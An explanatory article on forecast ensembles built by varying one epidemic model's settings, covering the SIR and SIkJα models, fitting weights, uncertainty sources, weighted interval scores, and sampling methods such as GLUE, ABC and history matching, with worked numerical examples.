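# Forecast ensembles made by varying the settings of one epidemic model

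## Epidemic models, their settings and the idea of an ensemble

An epidemic model is a set of rules, usually equations, for working out how many people an infection reaches and when. Health agencies use such models to estimate how many hospital beds they will need in the coming weeks, or how much a vaccination campaign might help. Each run of a model produces one curve, called a trajectory, which might show weekly hospital admissions from October to May. Nobody knows exactly how infectious this winter's influenza is, so a single trajectory makes a poor forecast. Modellers often run the same model many times with different settings and treat the resulting set of curves, called a single-model ensemble, as a range of plausible futures.

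### The SIR model

The usual starting point is the SIR model, which goes back to a 1927 paper by Kermack and McKendrick. (Their own version was more general and took account of how long ago each person caught the infection, as *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (2023) notes. The simple equations below have since taken over the name.) It sorts a population of $N$ people into the susceptible $S$, who can still catch the disease, the infectious $I$, who have it and can pass it on, and the recovered $R$, who are immune for good. Three equations give the rate at which each group grows or shrinks:

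$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone they met were susceptible. Only a fraction $S/N$ of them are susceptible, and the epidemic slows down as this fraction falls. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is the fraction of infectious people who recover each day, so a $\gamma$ of 0.1 means an average illness of ten days. Dividing $\beta$ by $\gamma$ gives the basic reproduction number, $R_0 = \beta/\gamma$, which is the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population. The $R$ in $R_0$ does not refer to the recovered group.

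Okolie (2026), in *Bayesian Inference in Epidemic Modelling*, uses the example of a town of 1,000 people with 10 infectious at the start, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, so $R_0 = 3$. In steps of one day, 0.3 × 990 × 10 / 1,000, or about 3 people, catch the infection on the first day and 1 recovers, which leaves about 12 infectious. On the second day there are about 3.5 new infections and 1.2 recoveries. Real software takes much smaller steps. The infectious group stops growing when $S$ has fallen to $N\gamma/\beta$, here 333 people, and about 304 people are infectious at that point. About 59 people are never infected, according to the final-size formula in Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*.

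Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 reduces the peak to about 238 people, while raising it to 0.35 increases the peak to about 359 and makes it come sooner. Together with the original curve, these two form a very small single-model ensemble. Halving both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ leaves $R_0$ and the height of the peak unchanged but makes the epidemic take twice as long, so $R_0$ alone does not determine the curve.

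### What a modeller can change

The numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are parameters of the equations, and modellers usually have to estimate them from data, which is called fitting. In the simplest method, least squares, the modeller runs the equations for many pairs of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, adds up the squared differences between each curve and the observed counts, and keeps the pair with the smallest total.

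Okolie tried a Bayesian version, which returns a range of credible values instead of one best pair, on 60 days of artificial data generated by the SIR model itself with random noise added. The method recovered $\beta$ as 0.300, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and $R_0$ as 2.95 against a true value of 3. Okolie then drew 100 pairs from the credible range and ran the model on each, which gave a band of trajectories to compare with the data. The estimates are close, but Okolie fitted the same equations that had produced the data, and no real epidemic follows those equations exactly.

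A hyperparameter is a setting that the modeller fixes before the fitting starts, such as how much last month's data count compared with last week's. *Fast and Accurate Forecasting of COVID-19 Deaths Using the SIkJα Model* (2020) uses a weighting factor of at most 1 to give recent data more influence on the fit. (SIkJα is a more flexible relative of the SIR model, which *The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections* (2022) proves to be a special case of it.) For example, if the weight is multiplied by 0.9 for each day of age, an error from ten days ago counts about a third as much as one from today. Two forecasters with the same equations and data can therefore get different values of $\beta$ because they chose different weights.

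Whether a quantity is a parameter or a hyperparameter is partly a matter of convenience. The 2020 SIkJα paper fixes one quantity in advance instead of estimating it, because this keeps the model linear during fitting and because the non-linear version gave worse results.

Starting conditions are the state of the population when the run begins. In Okolie's town, starting with 20 infectious people instead of 10 would make the early part of the curve arrive about three and a half days earlier. The number of susceptible people can matter far more. Huang and Morris show that infections rise at first only if $R_0 S(0)$ exceeds $N$. Okolie lists seasonal influenza with an $R_0$ of 1.5. At that value, an outbreak begins if 30% of people start the season immune, but not if 40% do. Surveys of immunity are seldom good enough to distinguish 30% from 40% with confidence.

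Finally, models differ in structure, meaning the equations themselves. The SEIR model adds an exposed group $E$, for people who have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on. Other models let immunity wear off, as it does with influenza, by moving people from $R$ back to $S$. The SIR model has no such route, whatever the values of $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the starting numbers.

### Four sources of uncertainty

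*Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* (Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues, 2021) sorts the reasons a model's output is uncertain into four types. The study used an individual-based model, which follows simulated people one by one, to compare four ways for the Netherlands to leave lockdown.

Parameter uncertainty comes first. Everybody agreed that distancing measures cut transmission, but by how much?

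The second type, which they call intrinsic uncertainty, comes from chance events inside the model. The SIR equations above have no chance events, so the same inputs always give the same curve. A stochastic version replaces the smooth flows with probabilities. In a short time $dt$, a new infection happens with probability $\beta S I\,dt/N$ and a recovery with probability $\gamma I\,dt$. Huang and Morris recommend this kind of model for small populations and for the first days of an outbreak, when a few chance contacts can change the course of the epidemic. In the Dutch model, Gugole and colleagues held every parameter fixed and changed only the seed of the random number generator. The peak number of intensive-care patients varied between 150 and 200 in a simulated population of one million.

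Parameters mattered more than the seed. When the team varied the policy settings as well, the seed accounted for no more than 5% of the variance in the peak. Uptake, the parameter for how far people follow the measures, accounted for at least 30% in each of the three strategies that used it, and for about 70% in the one that alternated lockdowns with openings.

The third type is uncertainty about initial conditions. The team set it aside, reasoning that the height of a peak doesn't depend on its date. A forecaster who has to give a number for the week after next can't ignore it, because a forecast that gets the peak's height right but its week wrong is still a bad one.

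The last type is model-form uncertainty, which arises when the model's structure is wrong or leaves something out, such as a route of transmission. Gugole and colleagues say that changing a model's inputs cannot measure this uncertainty, and that measuring it takes independent data or other models. Each of the 2,000 runs in their own ensemble used newly drawn parameters and a new random seed, so the ensemble covers two of the four types.

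Hyperparameters have no separate category in this scheme. Changing the weight on recent data affects the curve mostly by shifting the fitted values of $\beta$. Uncertainty about the weight differs from ordinary parameter uncertainty in that the data may provide little evidence about which weight is right.

### One model or several

In *Evaluation of new scientific information on Phyllosticta citricarpa* (2016), the plant health panel of the European Food Safety Authority uses "ensemble" for one model run several times with different starting conditions, parameter values or assumptions, and "multimodel ensemble" for runs of different models. In an earlier assessment, the authority had run an infection model for this fungus, which causes citrus black spot, with 48 combinations of parameter values at weather stations in Europe. At all but two stations, the highest run had conditions suitable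 for infection more than 20% of the time in at least one month. The lowest run was always at or near zero, so the result depended almost entirely on the choice of parameter values.

In US epidemic forecasting, "ensemble" on its own tends to mean a combination of outputs from multiple models, rather than from one model run with different settings. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*. Typically, a forecasting "hub" collects predictions from many teams, each with its own model, and averages them. These combinations have generally performed as well as their component models or better, though they don't always beat the best one. Because the models differ in structure, their disagreement reflects at least some of the uncertainty about structure, which the 48 citrus runs could not capture.

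Weather and climate scientists used both kinds of ensemble before epidemic modelers did. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has issued forecasts from many runs of one model since late 1992, at first with 33 runs from slightly different starting conditions. Climate researchers call an ensemble that varies one model's internal parameters a "perturbed physics ensemble", and the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, lists it beside the multi-model kind.

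### Forecasts, projections and scores

The same epidemic model can produce both forecasts and scenario projections. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, distinguish forecasts of what will happen from projections of what would happen if certain assumptions held, for example if half of all adults took a vaccine by December. A forecast that doesn't match the later data was wrong, but a projection may miss because only 35% of adults took the vaccine, and it is then hard to tell whether the model was also wrong. Testing a spread of trajectories against reality is therefore much easier with forecasts.

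Forecasters usually report the spread as prediction intervals. A central 80% prediction interval runs from the 10% quantile of the forecast to the 90% quantile. With 100 equally weighted trajectories, it spans the values left for a given week after removing the ten highest and ten lowest. Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside the interval. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater data, computes coverage for each date as the share of locations whose interval contained the true value. Over many weeks and places, 80% intervals should cover about 80% of observations. If they cover only 55%, the forecaster was overconfident and the trajectories were too close together.

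Coverage has an obvious loophole, since an interval from zero to a million admissions covers everything. The interval score closes it by charging for width. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it as follows, for an interval from $l$ to $u$ at level $1-\alpha$ and an observed value $y$:

$$IS_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbf{1}(y < l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - u)\,\mathbf{1}(y > u)$$

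The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so at most one of the two penalties applies. For an 80% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the penalty is 10 points for each admission by which the observed count falls outside the interval, compared with 40 points for a 95% interval.

The weighted interval score, or WIS, combines several such intervals with the forecast's median $m$:

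$$WIS = \frac{1}{K + 1/2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of intervals. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub in the US used 11, from a 10% interval up to a 98% one. Lower is better, and the units are those of the data, so one can read a WIS of 40 roughly as an error of 40 admissions. *EpiFlow* describes the score as the de facto standard in the field. Take two forecasts of a state's weekly admissions, each with a median of 150 and, to keep the sums short, a single 80% interval:

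| 80% interval | Observed | Width | Penalty | Interval score | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 150 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 6.7 |
| 130 to 170 | 150 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 2.7 |
| 100 to 200 | 220 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 43.3 |
| 130 to 170 | 220 | 40 | 500 | 540 | 59.3 |

The narrow forecast wins in a calm week and loses in a surge.

However, WIS penalizes overconfidence fairly lightly if the forecast was close. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27, and suppose that the observed count is 190, far above both means. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the observed value, is better for the first forecast because its wider spread made 190 slightly more probable. WIS is better for the second (87.8 against 103.9, where lower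 is better) because it was closer. A model can thus earn a good WIS even when its intervals are too narrow, which is a reason to check coverage separately.

These definitions do not cover how to produce an interval. Suppose a forecaster runs one model 100 times with different settings, drops the ten highest and ten lowest values, and publishes the remaining range as an 80% interval. That range depends on the forecaster's choice of settings. A more cautious forecaster would have chosen a wider set and published a wider interval from the same model and data. This raises the question of what the spread means as a statement of uncertainty. Another question is whether the spread includes structural error, the forecast error that would remain even with the best possible parameter values, when all 100 curves come from the same equations.

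## How one model produces many trajectories

SIkJα is simple enough to follow from the raw counts to a finished set of curves. Srivastava and Prasanna introduced the model in *Learning to Forecast and Forecasting to Learn from the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). A preliminary version had made their team one of the winners of a 2014 contest to forecast chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in 55 countries. In the name, S and I stand for susceptible and infected, k and J describe how the model groups past infections, and α is the weighting factor for recent data.

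### New infections from past infections

The SIR model tracks how many people are infectious today. SIkJα tracks when people caught the infection. Let $C(t)$ be the number of people infected before day $t$, and $\Delta C(t)$ the number infected on day $t$. In its most general form, the model is

$$\Delta C(t) = \frac{S(t)}{N}\sum_{\tau \ge 1} w(\tau)\,\Delta C(t-\tau)$$

The weight $w(\tau)$ is the average number of people that someone infected $\tau$ days ago would infect today if everyone were susceptible. The sum of the weights over all $\tau$ is the basic reproduction number $R_0$.

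A separate weight for every day would mean a lot of parameters to estimate from noisy daily counts. Srivastava and Prasanna therefore group the past into $k$ bins of $J$ days and use a single rate $\beta_i$ for each bin:

$$\Delta C(t) = \frac{S(t)}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i\,\big[\,C(t-(i-1)J) - C(t-iJ)\,\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the number of people infected during the $i$-th most recent bin. Suppose $k=2$ and $J=7$, with 700 infections in the past week and 500 in the week before. If the two rates are 0.12 and 0.05 and 80% of the population is susceptible, the model gives 0.8 × (0.12 × 700 + 0.05 × 500), or about 87 new infections today. Anyone infected more than two weeks ago no longer infects others.

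The two-week limit comes from the length of the COVID-19 quarantine. *Fast and Accurate Forecasting of COVID-19 Deaths Using the SIkJα Model* considers only bin widths $J$ from 7 to 14 days, because shorter bins would pick up the day-of-the-week variation in case reports.

### The SIR model as a special case

The proof that SIR is a special case of SIkJα takes three steps. In an SIR model that moves forward one day at a time, new infections are

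$$\Delta C(t) = \beta\,\frac{S(t)}{N}\,I(t)$$

The infectious group $I(t)$ consists of everyone who caught the infection earlier and has not yet recovered. Since a fraction $\gamma$ of infectious people recover each day, $(1-\gamma)^{\tau-1}$ of those infected $\tau$ days ago are still infectious:

$$I(t) = \sum_{\tau\ge1}(1-\gamma)^{\tau-1}\,\Delta C(t-\tau)$$

Putting this into the first equation gives the general form of SIkJα, with weights $w(\tau)=\beta(1-\gamma)^{\tau-1}$. For Okolie's town, where $\beta$ was 0.3 and $\gamma$ was 0.1, the weights are 0.3, 0.27, 0.243 and so on. They add up to 3, which is the town's $R_0$.

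(The published proof, in *The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections*, starts its sum at $\tau=0$, which puts today's infections on both sides of the equation. Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Instantaneous and Mechanistic Reproduction Numbers*, start theirs at one day in a similar derivation, and the argument works just as well.)

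The theorem holds when each day has its own weight. Once the modeller groups the days into bins, SIkJα only approximates SIR. With two bins of seven days, the town's weights for those 14 days add up to 2.31 out of 3, because some people in the SIR model stay infectious for more than two weeks. A regression would raise the two rates to make up for at least some of the missing infections.

Goldwasser and colleagues also work out the weights for the SEIR model. These depend on the lengths of the exposed and infectious stages, so newly infected people may contribute little at first. They conclude that a set of weights already contains assumptions about compartments, even if a forecaster thinks of it as a neutral input. SIkJα estimates its rates from data, and if $\beta_2$ comes out larger than $\beta_1$, the fitted model behaves like one with an exposed stage. The data can therefore determine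 a small part of what would otherwise be model structure, although all of these models still assume that everyone mixes at random.

### The share of infections that go unreported

The factor $S(t)/N$ depends on how many people have really had the infection, and health agencies only see the cases that someone reports. Suppose they see a constant fraction $p$ of infections, and let $Y(t)$ be the total number of reported cases, so that $Y(t)=p\,C(t)$. If nobody had immunity at the start, substituting this into the model gives

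$$\Delta Y(t) = \left(1-\frac{Y(t)}{pN}\right)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\,\big[\,Y(t-(i-1)J) - Y(t-iJ)\,\big]$$

The fraction $p$ cancels out of the sum and remains only in the first factor, the susceptible share. Early in an epidemic this factor is close to 1 whatever $p$ is, so $p$ is very hard to estimate.

Srivastava and Prasanna (2020), in *Data-driven Identification of Number of Unreported Cases for COVID-19*, simulated an epidemic in a population of one million, with a true $p$ of 1/10. They then forecast it using the correct transmission rates and setting $p$ to 1, 1/10 and 1/20. The three forecasts were similar until close to the peak and very different from then on. They also prove that more than one combination of $p$ and the transmission rate can fit the same counts in the tail of an epidemic, so waiting for more data doesn't necessarily help.

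The stretch in between does contain information about $p$, but the method still gives only a bound. For the spring of 2020, the pair concluded that true infections were at most 35 times the reported number in New York and at most 40 times in Illinois. Estimating $p$ is hard partly because people who are already immune or completely isolated have the same effect on the curve as a change in $p$.

In later versions of SIkJα, Srivastava took $p$ from data other than case counts. Antibody surveys in US states gave an estimate every two or three months, with an interval from which he took low and high values. From early 2022 he used measurements of the virus in wastewater instead. The calculation of the susceptible share also had to account for vaccination, new variants and waning immunity. These steps come before the regression, so for any given set of assumptions about immunity, $S(t)$ is a known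 series and the transmission rates are the only unknowns.

### Fitting the rates

With $S(t)$ known, the model is linear in the rates $\beta_i$, so ordinary regression can find them. The modeller chooses the rates that minimize

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha^{\,T-t}\,\big(\Delta Y_{\text{obs}}(t)-\Delta Y_{\text{fit}}(t)\big)^2$$

where $T$ is the latest day with data. An error from $d$ days ago has weight $\alpha^d$. At $\alpha=0.98$ a data point loses half its weight in about 34 days, and at $\alpha=0.9$ in less than a week. (Values of α from different papers are not always comparable. The July 2020 paper on COVID-19 deaths puts the weight inside the square, so the same α discounts old data twice as fast.)

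Linear regression has an exact solution that a computer finds almost instantly. In the July 2020 paper, estimating the case rates for every US state took 0.17 seconds on a two-core desktop. At that speed, an ensemble of several hundred refitted curves takes little computing time. Methods that estimate every parameter of a non-linear model at once are slower and, Srivastava argues, more likely to overfit, matching the noise in past data and forecasting badly.

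### Sub-scenarios

*The Variations of SIkJalpha Model* sorts the quantities in the COVID-19 version into three classes:

| Class | Where the value comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Regression on the observed counts | Transmission rates; rates at which infections lead to admissions and deaths |
| Selected | Grid search | $k$, $J$ and α |
| Provided or sampled | A scenario's assumptions, or a set of reasonable values | Share of infections reported; speed at which immunity wanes; protection from vaccines |

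In a grid search, the modeller tries every combination of settings from a short list and keeps the best one. The July 2020 version held back the last seven days of data, fitted the model to the rest with each combination of $k$ and $J$, and kept the combination with the smallest error on those seven days. For hospital admissions, the 2023 paper gives two values of $k$, three of $J$ and two of $\alpha$, or 12 combinations. For cases, it gives only one combination, $k=2$, $J=7$ and $\alpha=0.9$.

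The ensemble comes from varying the provided or sampled quantities. Each combination of their values is a sub-scenario, for example "one infection in four reported, immunity wanes slowly, vaccine protection high". For each sub-scenario, the program works out the susceptible population, runs the grid search, fits the rates and projects them forward to produce one trajectory. Three values for reporting, three for waning, three for vaccine protection and two for the share of a new variant would make 54 trajectories. Srivastava reports that the total is typically between 50 and 300, and he takes the forecast quantiles from this set.

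The program refits the model for each sub-scenario, so all the curves start from roughly the same place and separate later. If a sub-scenario assumes more past infections, fewer people are left to infect, and the regression estimates higher transmission rates so that the curve still matches recent counts. By contrast, raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.35 without refitting, as in the earlier SIR example, produces a curve that may not match last week's data.

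The full COVID-19 version takes about 25 seconds to run one sub-scenario for the US states. Running 300 sub-scenarios one after another would take about two hours, so the program runs them in parallel.

The first SIkJα paper already had an ensemble of two forecasts. Srivastava and Prasanna ran one with the same $k$, $J$ and α for every region and the other with the best values for each region, then plotted the gap between the two curves as a range. Both choices were reasonable ways to fit the model, and the data did not clearly favour either.

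### The influenza version

*Random Forest of Epidemiological Models for Influenza Forecasting* (2022) applies the model to hospital admissions, with $k=3$ and $J=7$. Admissions take the place of reported cases, and the fraction of infections that lead to an admission, written μ, takes the place of $p$. If $H(t)$ is the number of admissions so far, then $H(t)/\mu$ people have had influenza and the susceptible share is

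$$\frac{S(t)}{N} = 1-\frac{H(t)}{\mu N}$$

The ensemble uses five values of α, three values of μ and two values of a lag λ, which makes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 trajectories. With λ = 0, the model projects the rates fitted to all the data up to today, and with λ = 7 days, it projects the rates as they stood a week ago. The older rates do not reflect what happened last week, which is useful if late reports distorted last week's count but harmful if the epidemic really changed.

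In the COVID-19 version, a grid search picked one value of α. This version keeps all five values, which affects how far apart the trajectories are. A random forest, a machine-learning method, then learns how to combine the 30 trajectories into one forecast.

The version that the team deployed in 2022 instead fixed α at 0.98, which left two lags and three values of μ, or six fits. For each fit, it drew ten samples from the confidence interval of the rates (the range of rates reasonably consistent with the data), which gave 60 trajectories. The team introduced the five values of α in April 2022. The paper reports one of the three values of μ inconsistently, as 1/200 in the description of the model and 1/150 in the description of the deployed version.

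### Four trajectories by hand

Fitting choices alone can make the curves differ. For example, suppose a state has had 100, 120, 150 and 165 influenza admissions in the last four weeks. If we use one bin of one week ($k=1$) and ignore the fall in the number of susceptible people, the model reduces to "next week's admissions equal β times this week's", so β is a weekly growth factor. The three observed growth factors are 1.20, 1.25 and 1.10, so growth slowed in the last week.

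For a model of this form, the best β in weighted least squares has a simple formula. If $x$ is one week's count, $y$ is the next week's and $a$ is the weight of the pair, then

$$\beta = \frac{\sum a\,x\,y}{\sum a\,x^2}$$

With α = 0.5 per week, the latest pair has weight 1, the one before it 0.5 and the oldest 0.25:

| $x$ | $y$ | Weight $a$ | $a\,x\,y$ | $a\,x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 0.25 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
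| 120 | 150 | 0.5 | 9,000 | 7,200 |
| 150 | 165 | 1 | 24,750 | 22,500 |
| Total | | | 36,750 | 32,200 |

So β is 36,750 / 32,200, or 1.141. The forecast for four weeks ahead is 165 × 1.141⁴, about 280 admissions. (A weekly α of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.906 per day, close to the value of 0.9 for COVID-19 cases.)

To use week-old rates, the modeller leaves out the last pair, gives the pair before it a weight of 1 and fits again. The forecast still starts from the current 165 admissions. With two values of α and two lags, there are four trajectories:

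| α | Data used for the rates | Growth factor | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 1.167 | 193 | 306 |
| 0.5 | All | 1.141 | 188 | 280 |
| 1 | Up to a week ago | 1.230 | 203 | 377 |
| 0.5 | Up to a week ago | 1.237 | 204 | 386 |

The curves are 16 admissions apart after one week and 106 apart after four, because small differences in the growth factor compound. The lag matters more than α, since only the fits to all the data include the slowdown. Using α to put more weight on recent data lowers the forecast if the most recent growth factor in the fit is 1.10 and raises it if that factor is 1.25.

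If admissions kept growing at last week's rate of 10%, they would reach about 242 in four weeks, which is below all four trajectories. A smaller α would have covered that case, since the fit to all the data approaches 1.10 as α approaches zero.

We can now put the susceptible population back into the model, assuming that the state has a million people and that the season began with these four weeks. If one infection in 50 leads to an admission, the 535 admissions so far mean about 27,000 infections. If one in 200 does, they mean 107,000. Refitting the model with α = 1 and all the data gives a β of 1.183 in the first case and 1.234 in the second. The forecasts for next week are close, at 190 and 182 admissions. Four weeks ahead they are 272 and 186, and admissions in the one-in-200 case have already started to fall. Srivastava and Prasanna found the same pattern for unreported COVID-19 cases,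 where the unobserved ratio has little effect on the forecasts at first but a large effect later.

Sampling from the confidence interval would add another kind of variation. For the fit with α = 1 and all the data, the textbook formula gives β a standard error of 0.047. With only three pairs of observations, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.96 to 1.37, and the four-week forecasts at its two ends are 142 and 584. A real fit would use more data and have a narrower interval. The range from 280 to 386 in the table reflects only choices about how to fit the model and leaves out the uncertainty from estimating a growth rate with so little data.

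### What stays the same in every trajectory

The 30-trajectory design varies two fitting choices, α and λ, and one unobserved ratio, μ. The 60-trajectory design replaces the variation in α with sampling error in the rates. Neither design adds observation noise, the random variation in the counts themselves. In the example, the fit with α = 1 gives 117, 140 and 175 admissions for the last three weeks, when the actual numbers were 120, 150 and 165. There is no reason to expect future weeks to follow a smooth curve more closely than these did. Yet all of the projected curves are smooth, including those with sampled rates, because each one uses a fixed set of rates from start to finish.

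Because the rates are fixed, there are also no values of α, λ or μ that produce a trajectory in which transmission rates change partway through the forecast. The rates would change if people mixed less when schools closed for Christmas, or if a second strain of influenza arrived in January. All the trajectories assume random mixing and use the same formula for the susceptible share.

According to Srivastava, all sub-scenarios in the COVID-19 version shared the incorrect assumption that hospital admissions followed reported cases by at least a week. In most weeks, cases were reported so late that the two series lined up, and this made the US admission forecasts less accurate. Running more sub-scenarios could not have corrected the error because the lag was not among the sampled quantities. Srivastava removed the lag assumption from the model in February 2022.

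## Choosing which parameter values to run

The SIkJα ensembles run every combination of a few hand-picked values for each unknown quantity. Other modellers draw values at random, or run thousands of parameter sets and keep the ones that match past data. These designs can produce very different sets of curves from the same model, and the 90% quantile of the set means something different in each.

### Grids and Latin hypercubes

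A full grid runs every combination of parameter values. It is easy to explain, but each added parameter multiplies the number of runs. With three values per parameter, four parameters take 3⁴ = 81 runs, ten take 59,049 and 19 take about 1.2 billion. At one minute per run, these grids would take 81 minutes, 41 days and about 2,200 years.

A grid can also give too much weight to extreme values. If each of four parameters has a low, a middle and a high value, 16 of the 81 runs have every parameter at an extreme, and only one has them all in the middle. Counting all the runs equally treats each extreme as being as likely as the middle value, which forecasters rarely believe.

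Latin hypercube sampling spreads a fixed number of runs more efficiently than a grid. Suppose β may lie between 0.2 and 0.4 and γ between 0.05 and 0.15, and there is time for five runs. The modeller cuts each range into five equal slices and pairs the β slices with the γ slices at random, so that each slice is used in exactly one run. With 25 runs, a Latin hypercube tries 25 different values of β, whereas a five-by-five grid tries only five. An unlucky pairing can still put all the points near a diagonal, so many modellers use a "maximin" version, which spreads the points evenly over the ranges the modeller chose by making the smallest distance between any two points as large as possible.

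### Draws from distributions

Modellers who think some values are more likely than others can instead draw from a probability distribution, which can be based on published estimates. Zaplotnik, Gavrić and Medic (2020), in *Simulation of the COVID-19 epidemic on the social network of Slovenia*, ran a model of the country's two million residents 1,000 times. For $R_0$, they took the median of the published estimates, 2.68, and the medians of the published lower and upper confidence limits, 2 and 3.9, and fitted a skewed (log-normal) distribution to these values. They acknowledge that this is not the best method. For the share of infections that lead to a hospital stay, their preferred source gave no interval, so they used the relative error from another study. An ensemble like this reflects the estimates published by mid-2020, including differences between the places studied.

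In an uncontrolled epidemic, most of the variation in the Slovenian forecasts came from $R_0$. When few people were infected and control measures were in force, the randomly generated network of contacts mattered more, especially for short forecasts. In the Dutch exit-strategy study, the random seed accounted for at most 5% of the variance, but the outcome there was the highest peak in a long simulation, which chance affects less than next week's count in a small outbreak.

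Parameter distributions can also come from expert judgement. For uptake of the Dutch measures, Gugole and colleagues chose a distribution with a mean of 89% and a 95% range from 71% to 99%, because they assumed that most people would comply. They say they aimed for plausible distributions and do not claim that all of them are equally rigorous.

Bayesian fitting combines the data with a prior, a distribution that describes what the modeller thinks about the parameter values before seeing the data. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data for each set of parameter values. The product, rescaled to add up to 1, is the posterior. Okolie's 100 pairs of β and γ were draws from a posterior. Such draws are a sample of the parameter values that are credible given the data, the prior and the assumption that both the model and its description of the noise are correct.

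### Running widely and keeping what fits

A full likelihood is hard to calculate for many complex models. Three methods get around this by running the model over wide ranges and comparing the output with past data. The growth-factor model from the SIkJα example is small enough to show the differences. Weekly admissions were 100, 120, 150 and 165, and the model predicts each week as β times the week before. Here are five values of β:

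| β | Sum of squared errors | Largest error | Forecast four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,525 | 30 | 165 |
| 1.1 | 424 | 18 | 242 |
| 1.2 | 261 | 15 | 342 |
| 1.3 | 1,036 | 30 | 471 |
| 1.4 | 2,749 | 45 | 634 |

*The future of distributed models* (Beven and Binley, 1992) introduced generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) for models of river catchments, where quite different parameter sets may simulate a catchment equally well. The modeller scores each run on its fit to past data, discards runs that score below a threshold and uses the remaining scores as weights. The likelihood is called "generalised" because the score need not be a real probability. In the example, the modeller might use 1 divided by the sum of squared errors as the score and discard runs whose sum is above 1,100. This leaves the growth factors 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, with weights of 33%, 54% and 13%.

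Squaring the scores would be just as legitimate, and would lower the weight of the 471-admission curve from 13% to 4%. A cut-off of 500 would remove that curve. The modeller cannot determine either choice from the data, so GLUE quantiles are hard to interpret as probabilities unless the modeller can justify the score as a description of the actual errors.

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) uses simulated data in place of the likelihood. The modeller draws parameters from a prior, runs the model with its random noise, and measures the distance between the simulated and real data, often using summaries such as the height and week of the peak. The modeller keeps the parameters in the ensemble if the distance is below a tolerance. The basic version needs no weights because values that generate realistic data more often are also kept more often.

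With a very small tolerance, the accepted values are close to draws from the true posterior, provided the summaries keep all the information in the data about the parameters. But almost every run then fails the test, so building the ensemble takes a lot of computing time. A looser tolerance takes less time but usually makes the ensemble too wide. ABC also needs a model that generates noise, so for the growth-factor model, the modeller would first have to decide how much weekly counts vary at random.

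History matching works by ruling values out. Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation*, describe it for simulators that are too slow to run millions of times. They start with a maximin Latin hypercube and use those runs to train an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator that also estimates its own error. For each set of inputs $x$ they then calculate an implausibility:

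$$I(x) = \frac{|z - E(x)|}{\sqrt{V_{\text{obs}} + V_{\text{ens}} + V_{\text{code}} + V_{\text{disc}}}}$$

Here $z$ is the observation and $E(x)$ is the emulator's prediction. The four variances stand for measurement error, random variation between runs, the emulator's error and the discrepancy between the simulator and reality.

The usual cut-off of 3 comes from a theorem that any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of the mean. The modeller discards inputs that score above the cut-off, runs the simulator again in the region that remains, trains a better emulator there and repeats the process in "waves".

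The growth-factor model runs fast enough to need no emulator. Suppose the counts have a measurement error with a standard deviation of 8 and the other variances are zero. The largest error for β = 1.3 is 30, so its implausibility is 30/8 = 3.75 and the modeller rules it out, along with 1.0 and 1.4. If the modeller also allows a discrepancy with a standard deviation of 8, the denominator rises to 11.3 and the implausibility of 1.0 and 1.3 falls to 2.7, so both are kept. This one judgement about how wrong the model is widens the range of forecasts from 242–342 to 165–471.

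Andrianakis and colleagues applied the method to a simulator of HIV in Uganda with 22 inputs, which they matched to 18 observed quantities. After nine waves, a simulator run in the remaining region had a 65% chance of fitting all 18. For illustration, they set the discrepancy variance at 10% of the simulator's output variance, and they say that a full analysis would involve consulting experts about it. *History matching of a complex epidemiological model of human immunodeficiency virus transmission* (Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues, 2016) describes a later version that also emulates how the amount of random variation changes with the inputs. This version needed 43% fewer simulator runs.

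History matching can end with no acceptable inputs, which means the model cannot reproduce the data within the stated errors. Bayesian fitting would return a posterior even for such a model. When some inputs do remain, they are only the values that the data have not ruled out. The quantiles of this set are not probabilities, so a modeller who needs a posterior has to add a prior and a likelihood and reweight the samples.

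### Different parameters, same early data

Methods that keep every parameter set that fits the data are useful because many sets often fit about equally well. A parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value uniquely. With structural non-identifiability, the equations give identical output for different parameter sets, so even perfect data could not distinguish them. With practical non-identifiability, the outputs differ, but too little to detect in short or noisy data.

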